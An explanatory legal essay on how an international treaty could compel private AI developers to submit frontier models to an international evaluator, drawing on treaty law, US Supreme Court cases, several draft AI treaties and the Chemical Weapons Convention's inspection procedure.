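# Legal authority to compel private AI developers to submit models to an international evaluator

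## How a treaty between states reaches a private company

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Private companies own most of these models, and unless a law requires otherwise, the owner decides who may test them. One proposal for managing their dangers is an international evaluator, a body that several states set up or recognise to test AI models and report to those states. No treaty in force obliges anyone to submit a model to such a body. Governments would sign a treaty that did, but the models would be on the computers of companies that had not signed it.

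Chemical plants and deep-sea mining ships, like AI models, are often privately owned, and the existing treaties about them bind governments first. A government makes a promise to other governments, then uses its own law to put a matching duty on the company, which is the harder step.

### Who owes what

The basic rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make, keep and end treaties. Article 26 makes a treaty in force binding on its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to justify failing to perform. Under article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to them, and article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing.

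If a state ratifies a testing treaty but its legislature passes no law to implement it, the government may have no domestic legal power to give the evaluator access to a company's model. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the state cannot use that lack of power to justify breaching the treaty. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. A legislature's failure to act after ratification does not meet that condition.

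A private company is neither a party to the treaty nor an outside state, and treaty law binds only those subjects of international law that have accepted it. The clearest account of how a treaty can still reach a company comes from seabed mining, where private contractors explore the ocean floor beyond any state's territory and each needs a state to sponsor it. In the advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained what it means for a sponsoring state to have a "responsibility to ensure" that its contractor obeys the rules. The treaty obliges the state to use its power over companies of its nationality and under its control, and the rules then take effect for the contractor through domestic law.

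The judges read "ensure" as a duty of conduct. The state must do its utmost, which includes passing adequate laws and enforcing them with some vigilance, but it is not liable for every violation. If the state has done this and the contractor still breaks the rules, only the contractor is liable, even if some damage goes uncompensated. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, and measures that were once diligent enough may become inadequate as knowledge advances. A contract between the state and the company is not enough, partly because the seabed treaty requires laws and regulations, and partly because other states could not easily see such a contract and could not invoke it.

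The choice of verb in an AI treaty would therefore matter a great deal. If each party must "ensure" that developers give access, a state with a good statute and a serious enforcement record could meet its obligation even if one company hid a model, but if each party must itself "provide" access, the hidden model would put the state in breach. The first wording is easier to ratify but gives the evaluator a weaker guarantee of access. The seabed opinion interprets only one treaty, and a court reading a different treaty would start from that treaty's own words.

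### Direct effect and implementing legislation

Ratifying a treaty has different domestic effects in different states. In the Netherlands, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone become binding on people and companies after publication. In Britain, a treaty does not change the domestic duties of people or companies until Parliament passes a statute to carry it out, called implementing legislation. Lawyers call a treaty self-executing when domestic courts apply it without such a statute.

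The two systems probably differ less for model testing than they appear to. Even a Dutch judge would need a provision that specifies which models it covers, what kind of access is required, and by what date. A clause requiring governments to "adopt measures" gives the judge nothing to enforce against a developer, and a fine normally needs a statute, so the Netherlands would most likely legislate too.

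The United States falls between these systems, and its rules matter especially because so many leading developers are American. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but the courts do not apply all of them directly. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder, and the police had never told him that he could have his consulate notified of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between countries, ruled that the United States had violated a treaty on consular relations and owed 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that neither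 the ruling nor the memorandum bound Texas.

Everyone in the case agreed that the United States owed the review under international law, but they disagreed about whether that obligation was binding in domestic law. The Court held that a treaty is domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute implementing it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be self-executing and the United States ratified it on those terms. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the justices read as a promise of future action by the political branches. The Charter's only remedy for disobedience is a referral to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. This diplomatic remedy suggested to the justices that the treaty's makers had not meant judges to enforce the treaty.

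A testing treaty would probably fail this test, because its drafters would likely write "each party undertakes" and send disputes to a meeting of the parties. The evaluator also could not easily go to an American court on its own. The justices cited the rule that American courts do not generally enforce foreign judgments ordering private parties to do something other than pay money, and an evaluator's demand that a company open up its model looks much like such an order.

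According to *Medellín*, Congress is responsible for turning a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law, and ratifying a treaty on the understanding that it is non-self-executing implicitly forbids the president to do so unilaterally. The president may still use other lawful means to comply with the treaty, such as powers granted by existing statutes. A later federal statute overrides an inconsistent treaty inside the United States, so a new Congress could cancel the duty on developers while the country remained bound under international law.

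The U.S. Supreme Court addressed whether Congress has the power to pass a statute implementing a treaty in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds. Lower federal courts had struck down a 1913 act protecting the birds, accepting arguments that they belonged to the individual states. The United States then made a treaty with Great Britain to protect birds that crossed between the United States and Canada, Congress passed a new act to carry it out, and Missouri sued to stop the federal game warden from enforcing the act. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the treaty was valid, there could be no dispute about the statute. Congress could therefore do with a treaty what it perhaps could not do without one. Holmes accepted that the treaty power has limits, and looked for them in the Constitution's "prohibitory words".

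For AI, this is more a fallback than a necessity, since Congress can very likely regulate frontier developers under its ordinary power over interstate and foreign commerce. The Constitution's prohibitions are the greater concern. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the Fifth requires payment when the government takes private property. Nothing in Holmes's reasoning lets a treaty override either amendment.

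The third case concerns how courts read such statutes once Congress has passed them. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, went to the home of her husband's lover at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the woman's car door, mailbox and door knob, causing one minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines toxic chemicals broadly enough to include what she used. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice John Roberts concluded for the U.S. Supreme Court that the statute did not cover her conduct. He reasoned that local crime is mainly the responsibility of the individual states, and that courts need a clear indication from Congress before they read a federal statute as taking over that responsibility. Bond had also asked the Court to limit or overrule *Missouri v. Holland*. The Court did not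 decide that question, so the 1920 rule still stands, but it is less secure than its age suggests.

The thumb burn in *Bond* is only a limited guide here. Roberts stressed how unusual the case was, and a developer's refusal to admit an international evaluator is hardly a local assault that Pennsylvania could deal with by itself. Still, courts could read a statute narrowly if it merely required "any person" to "cooperate with international evaluation", so Congress would do well to define the models, developers and access it has in mind. *Bond* also restates the presumption that federal statutes do not apply outside the United States unless Congress clearly provides that they do. That presumption matters more here because frontier developers can train their models abroad.

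### The chain from treaty to penalty

Together, these rules form a chain of six links. The table shows the chain for a developer's home state, the state whose law governs the company because it is incorporated or based there.

| Link | What has to happen | Who is in breach if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty | The home state accepts a duty to have models tested | Nobody, if the state never joined |
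| Implementing statute | The legislature puts a matching duty on developers | The state; the company owes nothing yet |
| National authority | The government gives an office the power and staff to act | The state |
| Order to the company | The authority tells a named developer what to provide and when | The state, if the authority does not act or a court blocks it |
| Access | The developer lets the evaluator test the model | The company, under domestic law; the state too, if it promised a result |
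| Penalty | The authority or a court punishes refusal until the company gives way | The state, if it lets the refusal stand |

The right-hand column applies the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, general rules that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under these rules, a state can breach its obligations by failing to act as well as by acting, even if its domestic law permits the conduct. The legislature, the executive, the courts and regional governments all count as the state. The state is therefore in breach if parliament rejects the implementing bill, a ministry never staffs the office or a judge quashes the order, even if each acted properly under the constitution.

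A private company's refusal to admit the evaluator counts as the state's act only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the refusal as its own. If a company refuses because its government privately told it to, the refusal is therefore the state's act, although the instruction may be hard to prove.

The other parties have fairly blunt remedies for a breach. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets them respond to a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Refusing access under a testing treaty would surely qualify. The other parties may then suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state, and any other party may suspend it for itself if the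 breach radically changes every party's position. That last condition suits a treaty whose members hold back only because their rivals do. But all of these remedies reduce testing, even though the states using them wanted more of it.

### What "submitting a model" can mean

The fifth link is access, and a treaty drafter could easily leave its form unspecified. The most limited form is API access, in which the evaluator sends the model queries over a network and reads the answers. The company keeps the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. This intrudes little on the developer's property, but the evaluator sees only the model's behaviour and has to trust that the model answering is the one the treaty covers.

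Testing on the developer's premises gives the evaluator more access. Its staff work on the company's own machines and can examine the model's internals and records, but the weights stay in the building. The law on searching private property then applies, and export law may too, because some of the staff will be foreign nationals. Transferring the weights to the evaluator is the most intrusive option. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the evaluator could test it without the company watching, and a leak would give away the product itself. Disputes over trade secrets and compensation would be most intense in this case.

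Testing a model and sharing it are also separate obligations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists them as different hypothetical rules. One requires regular tests of frontier models for risks to international security. Others require sharing access to models internationally, either to a specific model or to the best ones available. A state could accept the testing rule and reject the sharing rules, and a treaty that used only the word "submission" would leave it unsure which it had accepted. The rule about the best models is also harder to check, because API access to one model cannot show whether the developer has a better one.

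### Which state can give the order

Suppose a company incorporated in the United States trains a frontier model in a data centre in Norway and sells access to customers in Japan. All three states have some jurisdiction over the company, each on a different legal basis.

The United States has jurisdiction over its own companies by nationality, so it can order one to answer the evaluator's queries or hand over the weights wherever the servers are, provided Congress has made clear that the statute applies abroad. The seabed treaty that ITLOS interpreted also uses nationality, and extends jurisdiction to companies that a state or its nationals effectively control, which makes it harder for a company to avoid regulation through a foreign subsidiary. However, an American order does not give anyone the right to enter a building in Norway.

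Norway has jurisdiction over the data centre because it is on Norwegian territory. It can compel the operator to let inspectors in, and can seize the machines if necessary. But this power lasts only while the model stays in Norway, and the company can copy the weights to another country and train its next model there.

Japan has jurisdiction through market access. It can make testing a condition of sale even if the company has no office or computers in Japan. The European Union's powers over AI models rest largely on the same basis. The company can always leave the market, so Japan's leverage depends on how much that market is worth to the company. Market access gives Japan no authority over a model that the company uses only internally.

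An evaluator would be in the strongest position if all three states joined the treaty. If only Japan joined, under article 34 the other two would have no duty to help, and the United States could even forbid the company to hand over what Japan demanded. The company would then have to break one state's law or give up its Japanese customers.

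## What draft AI treaties require of private developers

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners outside government have drafted several treaties and treaty outlines for advanced AI. Most mainly limit how large a model anyone may train, and use testing to enforce or adjust that limit. They measure size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Only a few phrases in each text connect a state's promise to what a company must do.

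The draft treaty that covers inspection most fully is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its writers admit that they are not well versed in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a similar draft that would put the United States and China in charge. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) outlines a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would test models above a size threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is older and shorter. *Domestic frontier AI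 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains no draft articles, but proposes an agency that would certify each country's regulation of AI, and a linked agreement to keep advanced chips from countries without a certificate.

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | Link between the state and its companies |
|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Officials of a new international agency | The state must "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits |
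| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body | The same phrase |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | States "bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions" |
| Miotti | Nobody yet; states would negotiate a protocol | The state must "impose its own regulations on artificial intelligence developers" |
| Belfield | National regulators and institutes, with an international agency checking them | National law, which a state needs in order to import advanced chips |

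### From the state's promise to the company's model

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must send a report, including all the training code, to a new International Superintelligence Agency before the run starts. It must also "provide" agency staff with supervised access to all data and, on request, with checkpoints (saved copies of the model weights), including the finished model. Because the verb is "provide" and not "ensure", the state would be in breach whenever a company withheld a checkpoint.

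The draft requires states to hand over models but does not explicitly require them to pass the laws they would need to obtain those models from developers. Article IX requires each party to "enact or amend legal statutes as necessary", but only so that a national agency can punish people and organisations for banned research. A government acting in good faith would probably infer a duty to legislate for model submission too, since it cannot deliver weights it does not have. But a legislature could approve the treaty and then dispute whether it had to pass a statute. Adding a sentence to article IV that requires one would prevent this.

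Neither this draft nor the one by Scher and colleagues defines "jurisdiction". If an American company trained a model in Norway, the text would not settle which country must report the run.

Under article XIII, the agency "may require evaluations and other tests" of models trained within the limits, and its own officials run them at its facilities or at monitored data centres. The article does not specify who the agency can impose this requirement on. The tests have the narrow purpose of helping to decide whether the size limits need changing. Article XIII sets no standard that a developer's finished model must pass, although article IV lets the agency order a pause in training if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

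One clause, in Article X, applies almost directly to companies. It makes any contract term that would stop an employee from reporting violations "void and unenforceable". A Dutch court could perhaps apply the clause as written, but a British court would need a statute first, and an American court probably would too.

Scher and colleagues go further on access. Under their draft, any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the training facility, and either side can refuse. To carry this out, Congress would have to give a Chinese government official a veto over what an American company does on its own premises. In their commentary on the article about chips, Scher and colleagues recognise that private industry needs a domestic law. They cite the 1998 US statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention and the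 amendment of the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. They also suggest that the US government could use compulsory purchase to gather privately owned chips into monitored sites. But neither the article on chips nor the one on training contains a duty to legislate.

The Miotti draft is more explicit about domestic law but much weaker on access. Above 10^21 FLOP, each state undertakes to regulate so that developers "must show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards", with third-party auditing as one example. In Article V(4), each state "recognizes the need" for a protocol that would let independent evaluators investigate within its borders, but undertakes only to negotiate one in good faith. A state could negotiate for years without admitting any evaluators and still comply. After *Medellín*, the verb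 "undertakes" would probably also mean that the treaty alone imposes no duty on an American developer.

The institutes in the outline by Scholefield and colleagues would examine models during development with grey-box or white-box access, which means they would see some or all of a model's internal workings, possibly including the weights. An institute would need legal power to demand this access from an unwilling company, and the outline leaves each state to provide that power.

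### Drafts that assume governments control the developers

Some of the most detailed technical work does not deal with private developers at all. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that governments are "playing a major role in AI development" and that future big projects will be "state-involved efforts". They ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement, and they plan for a wealthy state trying to cheat.

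A state can order a laboratory it runs to admit inspectors, but a private laboratory has property rights and can take its government to court. The assumption that states will run the laboratories may come true, and Scher and Thiergart point out that many of their methods would also work for regulating companies. However, most of the methods depend on inspectors already having access. Inspectors count chips in a data centre, interview staff or re-run a declared computation, and a private owner could refuse any of these unless a law required it to agree.

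*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions legal authority over private developers only briefly. The inspected party may be a private institution or a government, and a government "could constrain private companies within its territory as part of the agreement". The working paper does not cover how a government would do so, who should inspect, or who should punish. These omissions are reasonable in a technical study, but a treaty drafter could adopt the whole inspection system and still have no legal means of applying it to a company.

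Even the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, much of which is plainly about companies, sometimes treats states as the developers. Under Article XIII, parties will not gain access to models "they did not train" unless "the model owner" grants it. This wording implies that states train the models, although the exception refers to an owner.

### What happens to the company's secrets

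Model weights, training code and training data are often trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The draft treaties differ most in who may see this information.

Under the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the agency would log access to data and protect the data against copying. It would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. Its director-general could also release details to governments or the public after deciding that this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction". That exception is very broad, and a developer would have no say in its use. Disclosing a whistleblower's identity without authority would violate the treaty, but the draft has no matching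 rule for a company's secrets and provides no compensation if they leak.

Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the training facility. This offers limited protection, because the joint technical body can still ask for checkpoints and shares information about declared runs with the US and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of inspections leaking sensitive information as a drawback of their plan.

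Scholefield and colleagues avoid much of this by keeping the deepest access within the developer's own country. They report an argument that national institutes may be able to examine the internals only of models developed in their own jurisdiction, so institutes would have to accept each other's results. Accredited private firms could audit security and management, which probably exposes less. A company would surely prefer this arrangement, but a foreign government would have to rely on another government's report instead of testing the model itself.

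Belfield would have inspectors visit only the largest data centres, where they might check a few randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. This caution has a precedent in the 1990s, when the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of exposing its trade secrets. Counting and checking chips does not test a model, so Belfield relies on national institutes for that. Miotti's draft has no clause on trade secrets.

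Scher and Thiergart describe a technical fix that might ease the problem, which is to test the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The evaluator could test the model without seeing its weights, and the company would not see the test questions. If the environment also confirmed that the same weights and code were in use during testing and after release, the evaluator would no longer have to rely on the company's assurance that it was testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the chips of 2024 could withstand attacks by a determined state, but a private developer is usually less capable of attacking them.

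### When a company or a state refuses

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let the agency deny permission for a training run if the developer withholds data beforehand. This is a strong threat while the developer still wants to train. But if the developer has already trained a model of permitted size and refuses to hand over the final weights, the agency can no longer stop that run.

The remaining procedure is between states. When another party raises a concern, the developer's government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The agency's 15-member council can then approve, by majority, a challenge inspection, which one party demands of another on suspicion of a violation. The country where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. A company could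 probably use up those 24 hours by insisting on a court order. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions are the only remedy a foreign state could use against a company without going through the company's government. They include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Article XII allows them as a last resort against "a State or other actor" that is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, and another clause presumes that unauthorised training beyond the limits has that aim. Refusing to hand over a model of permitted size would be unlikely to meet this test by itself. For such a refusal, the draft depends on fines and court orders, but no clause requires the company's government to create them.

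Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a council approves challenge inspections. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and it needs consensus for any decision to act. Taken alone, that rule would let either country veto an inspection of its own companies.

The outline by Scholefield and colleagues contains a gap that a company could exploit by withholding its model. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But states must pause development only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable. An institute that has not seen the model has made no such determination, so the state would not have to order a pause. A rule that development stops until the institute is satisfied would close the gap.

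*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear inspections, or define the refusal itself as a violation. The first approach works better when a government refuses than when a company does. A developer might refuse only to protect its trade secrets while its government was suing it for access, and it would be odd to infer from this that the government was cheating. Defining refusal as a violation is simpler because nobody has to guess the motive.

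Miotti's treaty leaves states to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. But it requires each state to develop and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a dangerous training run or cutting off API access to a dangerous model. A state could hardly show that it was able to do this to a private company without first giving itself the legal authority, so the testing requirement might lead to legislation that the evaluator clause does not bring about.

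### Inspecting companies or certifying regulators

In the drafts from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and from Scher and colleagues, international or foreign officials inspect a company's model directly. Under certification, national regulators instead make companies submit to testing, and an international body assesses the regulators.

The best reason for sending in outside inspectors is that rival states do not trust each other's regulators. Each state has an interest in approving its own leading developer's models. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about asking owners to submit their chips for monitoring voluntarily, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. Even Scholefield and colleagues, who rely on national institutes to test models, think that having an international institution carry out inspections might help by reducing suspicion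 between states.

Direct inspection by an international body changes who sees the model, but the home state still has to compel the company, because an international inspector has no power to force entry to a developer's premises in California. Direct inspection may also make refusal more likely, since the people examining the weights could be nationals of a rival country.

In Belfield's scheme, national governments compel companies from the start. Companies must tell their government about large training runs, report on their security and share safety test results. Over time, independent testers also get access to the model and perhaps its weights. A company that refuses may lose the right to accumulate advanced chips. The international agency develops common standards and checks whether states comply, and those that don't cannot import the chips. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others,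 as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, is closer to pure certification. An international organisation would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Belfield regards the two proposals as points on a spectrum, because the agency in Belfield's scheme would also monitor firms and data centres and might one day inspect them.

The argument for certification is that states already know how to create the powers it needs. A national authority issues the order under national law, the company can appeal to the courts of its own country, and foreigners need not see the weights. The number of companies is also manageable, since Belfield expected only five to ten of the world's biggest to matter. The chip incentive should last too, because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a company that had stockpiled them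 would soon fall behind.

The threat of a chip embargo is weakest against the United States, which is home to many of the leading developers. An embargo hurts countries that import chips, and Belfield lists the United States among those that control the supply chain, along with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The other four could in theory cut it off, but they seem unlikely to do so over one company's refusal to admit testers. The agency would also hesitate to withdraw a country's certificate over one refusal, because all of that country's companies would lose access to chips. Belfield concedes other drawbacks, including more smuggling, resentment from countries left outside, and friction with China.

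Certification still looks like a better starting point than direct inspection for compelling a private company, because inspection requires the same domestic powers and also brings in a foreign official. A state that has those powers can later let international staff attend the tests. Belfield expects roughly this order, with on-site inspections coming last, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency did not agree on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

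### Leaving the treaty

A home state that does not want to force its developer to comply can also withdraw from the treaty. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires twelve. Both allow withdrawal if the state "decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so it could cite an evaluator's demand for the model weights of its best company as the extraordinary event.

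*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes leaving its draft treaty very expensive. During the twelve-month withdrawal period, the state must move all large clusters of AI chips out of its territory into approved control or make them permanently unusable. A large cluster is any with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover a great deal of private property. The owners would want compensation, but a state willing to leave the treaty might not be willing to pay them.

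In the most thorough study of exit, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement's limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing the limits, whatever the purpose of those conditions.

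The four-month withdrawal period could end before a court ruled on a developer's challenge to an access order. Withdrawal would not automatically free the developer, because a national statute requiring access stays in force until the legislature repeals it, unless the statute was tied to the treaty from the start. A drafter who wanted testing to survive a change of government would therefore have the treaty require a statute that does not depend on the country's membership.

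## International inspectors in private chemical plants under US law

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which Scher and colleagues cite as a model, turns the US government's promise to admit foreign inspectors into rules for each inspection of a company. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that administers the 1993 convention. Most of the American plants they may visit make ordinary commercial chemicals and have no connection with weapons.

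### What the convention requires of governments

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a duty of conduct with something closer to a promise of a result. Each party must adopt measures to "ensure" that toxic chemicals on its territory are used only for permitted purposes, and must "grant" inspectors access to facilities.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to adopt the measures it needs to carry out the convention, through its own constitutional processes. The AI drafts lack this requirement. Article VII also requires each party to ban people and companies from doing what the convention forbids states to do, set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW, and report the laws it has passed.

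Most parties were slow to pass the laws that the convention expressly required. By February 2006, almost nine years after it took effect, only 35% of parties had adopted all the necessary laws and regulations, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a five-year review by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that hosts the inspectors. The United States was slow too. Article VI gave each party 30 days to declare its chemicals and plants, but Congress took 18 months after ratification to pass the statute, and the first American industry declarations reached the OPCW in March 2000. The first inspection of a private plant took place that May, three years after the treaty came into force, a period in which an AI developer would replace a frontier model several times.

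Under Article IX, any party may demand a challenge inspection at any facility or location in another party's territory, whether or not the owner has declared it, and the other party must permit it. The OPCW must give the government at least 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither state involved may take part in that decision. This rule is the reverse of the veto in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

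### The Senate's conditions

The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions, binding on the president, to its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents of the treaty negotiated the conditions together, and the vote was 74 to 26.

Condition 28, which matters most for a private company, requires the government to get a warrant if the owner of a site withholds consent. A routine inspection needs an administrative search warrant, and a challenge inspection needs a criminal one. The Arms Control Association traces this condition to a fear that the OPCW would carry out unreasonable searches of citizens and businesses. Under condition 12, the convention does not require or authorise anything that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". Condition 18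 keeps chemical samples in the country. Under condition 16, if an OPCW employee discloses an American company's secrets and causes it a loss, the United States withholds half its annual contribution until the OPCW lifts the employee's immunity or the company is satisfied. Under another section of the U.S. Code, a company can sue the US government for compensation if OPCW staff take its property.

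The senators held other countries to a higher standard, declaring that the convention served American interests only if every party complied strictly, "measured by performance and not by efforts". Another party could apply the same standard to the United States and treat an American judge's refusal to issue a warrant as noncompliance.

### From the OPCW's notice to the plant gate

Congress wrote the Senate's warrant rules and the rest of the inspection procedure into the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The procedure begins when the OPCW tells the State Department, which acts as the National Authority, that a team is coming. The department must then give the owner and the operator written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice must include the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site, the times, and the inspectors' names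 and titles. BIS separately asks for the plant's consent. Under BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the plant has four hours to agree before BIS seeks a warrant.

The time a judge has to act depends on the chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by the risk they pose and their commercial use. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and their close relatives, Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals with limited commercial production, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. A fourth class, unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, covers a wide range of plants that could in principle be converted to make more dangerous chemicals.

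| Inspection | Notice to the US government | Longest duration | Limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, routine | 24 hours before the team enters the country | Set in an agreement for each facility | Set by the OPCW according to risk |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the plant | 96 hours | Two a year per site |
| Schedule 3 and unscheduled organic chemicals | 120 hours before the team reaches the plant | 24 hours | Two a year per site, and 20 a year nationally for both classes together |
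| Challenge | 12 hours before the team enters the country | 84 hours | None fixed |

At a Schedule 2 plant, the State Department and the owner could use up ten of the 48 hours, leaving 38 to get a warrant. That is feasible only because the statute specifies what the government must show the judge.

The owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". A separate clause in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* chapter bars the government from getting around this by making companies waive their constitutional rights in return for federal contracts or other benefits. Congress could leave that clause out of an AI statute, and federal agencies might then be able to buy only from developers that had agreed to testing, within whatever limits the courts place on such conditions.

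An American team led by BIS always escorts the inspectors, and it must include an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably so that companies don't have to worry about being investigated for unrelated violations. Under the U.S. Code, the president must also give great weight to certain objections to individual inspectors, including a belief that someone's participation would threaten the country's security or "economic well-being". No court can review such an objection. In an AI treaty, a president could use the same power to exclude inspectors with ties to a rival country's developers, and the rival would surely exclude inspectors with ties to American developers.

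Once inside, the team may examine records, equipment, processes and buildings that bear on compliance. The leader of the American escort decides whether each request for access is reasonable. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* recommends ways for companies to protect their secrets, such as covering equipment, blacking out unrelated text, planning the route to avoid sensitive areas, and logging off computers. Companies have to identify what is secret, because the escorts will not do it for them. Most of these methods would work at an AI developer's offices, but logging off the computers would prevent inspectors from examining the models.

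### What the judge must see

If the owner of a declared plant refuses, the government applies for an administrative warrant, a court order for a regulatory inspection that rests on a neutral selection plan and not on suspicion of crime. The judge hears only the government unless the government asks otherwise. Under the U.S. Code, the judge must promptly issue the warrant if the government submits an affidavit, a sworn statement, showing that:

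- (A) the convention is in force for the United States;
- (B) the site has to report data and is open to routine inspection;
- (C) the purpose is to check the site's declarations and, depending on the class of chemical, that nobody is making undeclared warfare agents or diverting chemicals;
- (D) the affidavit identifies the items, documents and areas to search or seize;
- (E) the site has had no more than one routine inspection that calendar year, unless it is a Schedule 1 facility, and the visit will not take the national total for Schedule 3 and unscheduled organic sites above 20;
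- (F) the OPCW chose the site by the convention's procedures, which means weighted random selection for Schedule 3 and unscheduled organic sites, and an assessment of risk for the others;
- (G) the inspection will fall between stated dates and times;
- (H) it will not exceed the convention's time limits unless the owner agrees.

Item (E) counts only the inspections that have already taken place that year, so a judge may still authorise a second after the first. The BIS rules accordingly set the maximum at two a year.

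None of these items requires any sign of wrongdoing by the company. The judge checks that the OPCW followed its own procedure and that the visit has limits. Those limits restrict what the inspectors can do, but the owner has almost no chance of keeping them out.

### Why a warrant at all

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. In criminal cases, probable cause means good grounds to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A routine inspection cannot meet that standard because it is meant for sites that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

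The U.S. Supreme Court found a way around this in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). San Francisco had prosecuted Roland Camara for repeatedly refusing to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The Court held that inspectors needed a warrant if the occupant objected, but it loosened what counted as probable cause. A city could get a warrant by showing that it had reasonable standards for inspecting an area, based on factors such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection. In a companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court extended the warrant requirement to a locked commercial warehouse.

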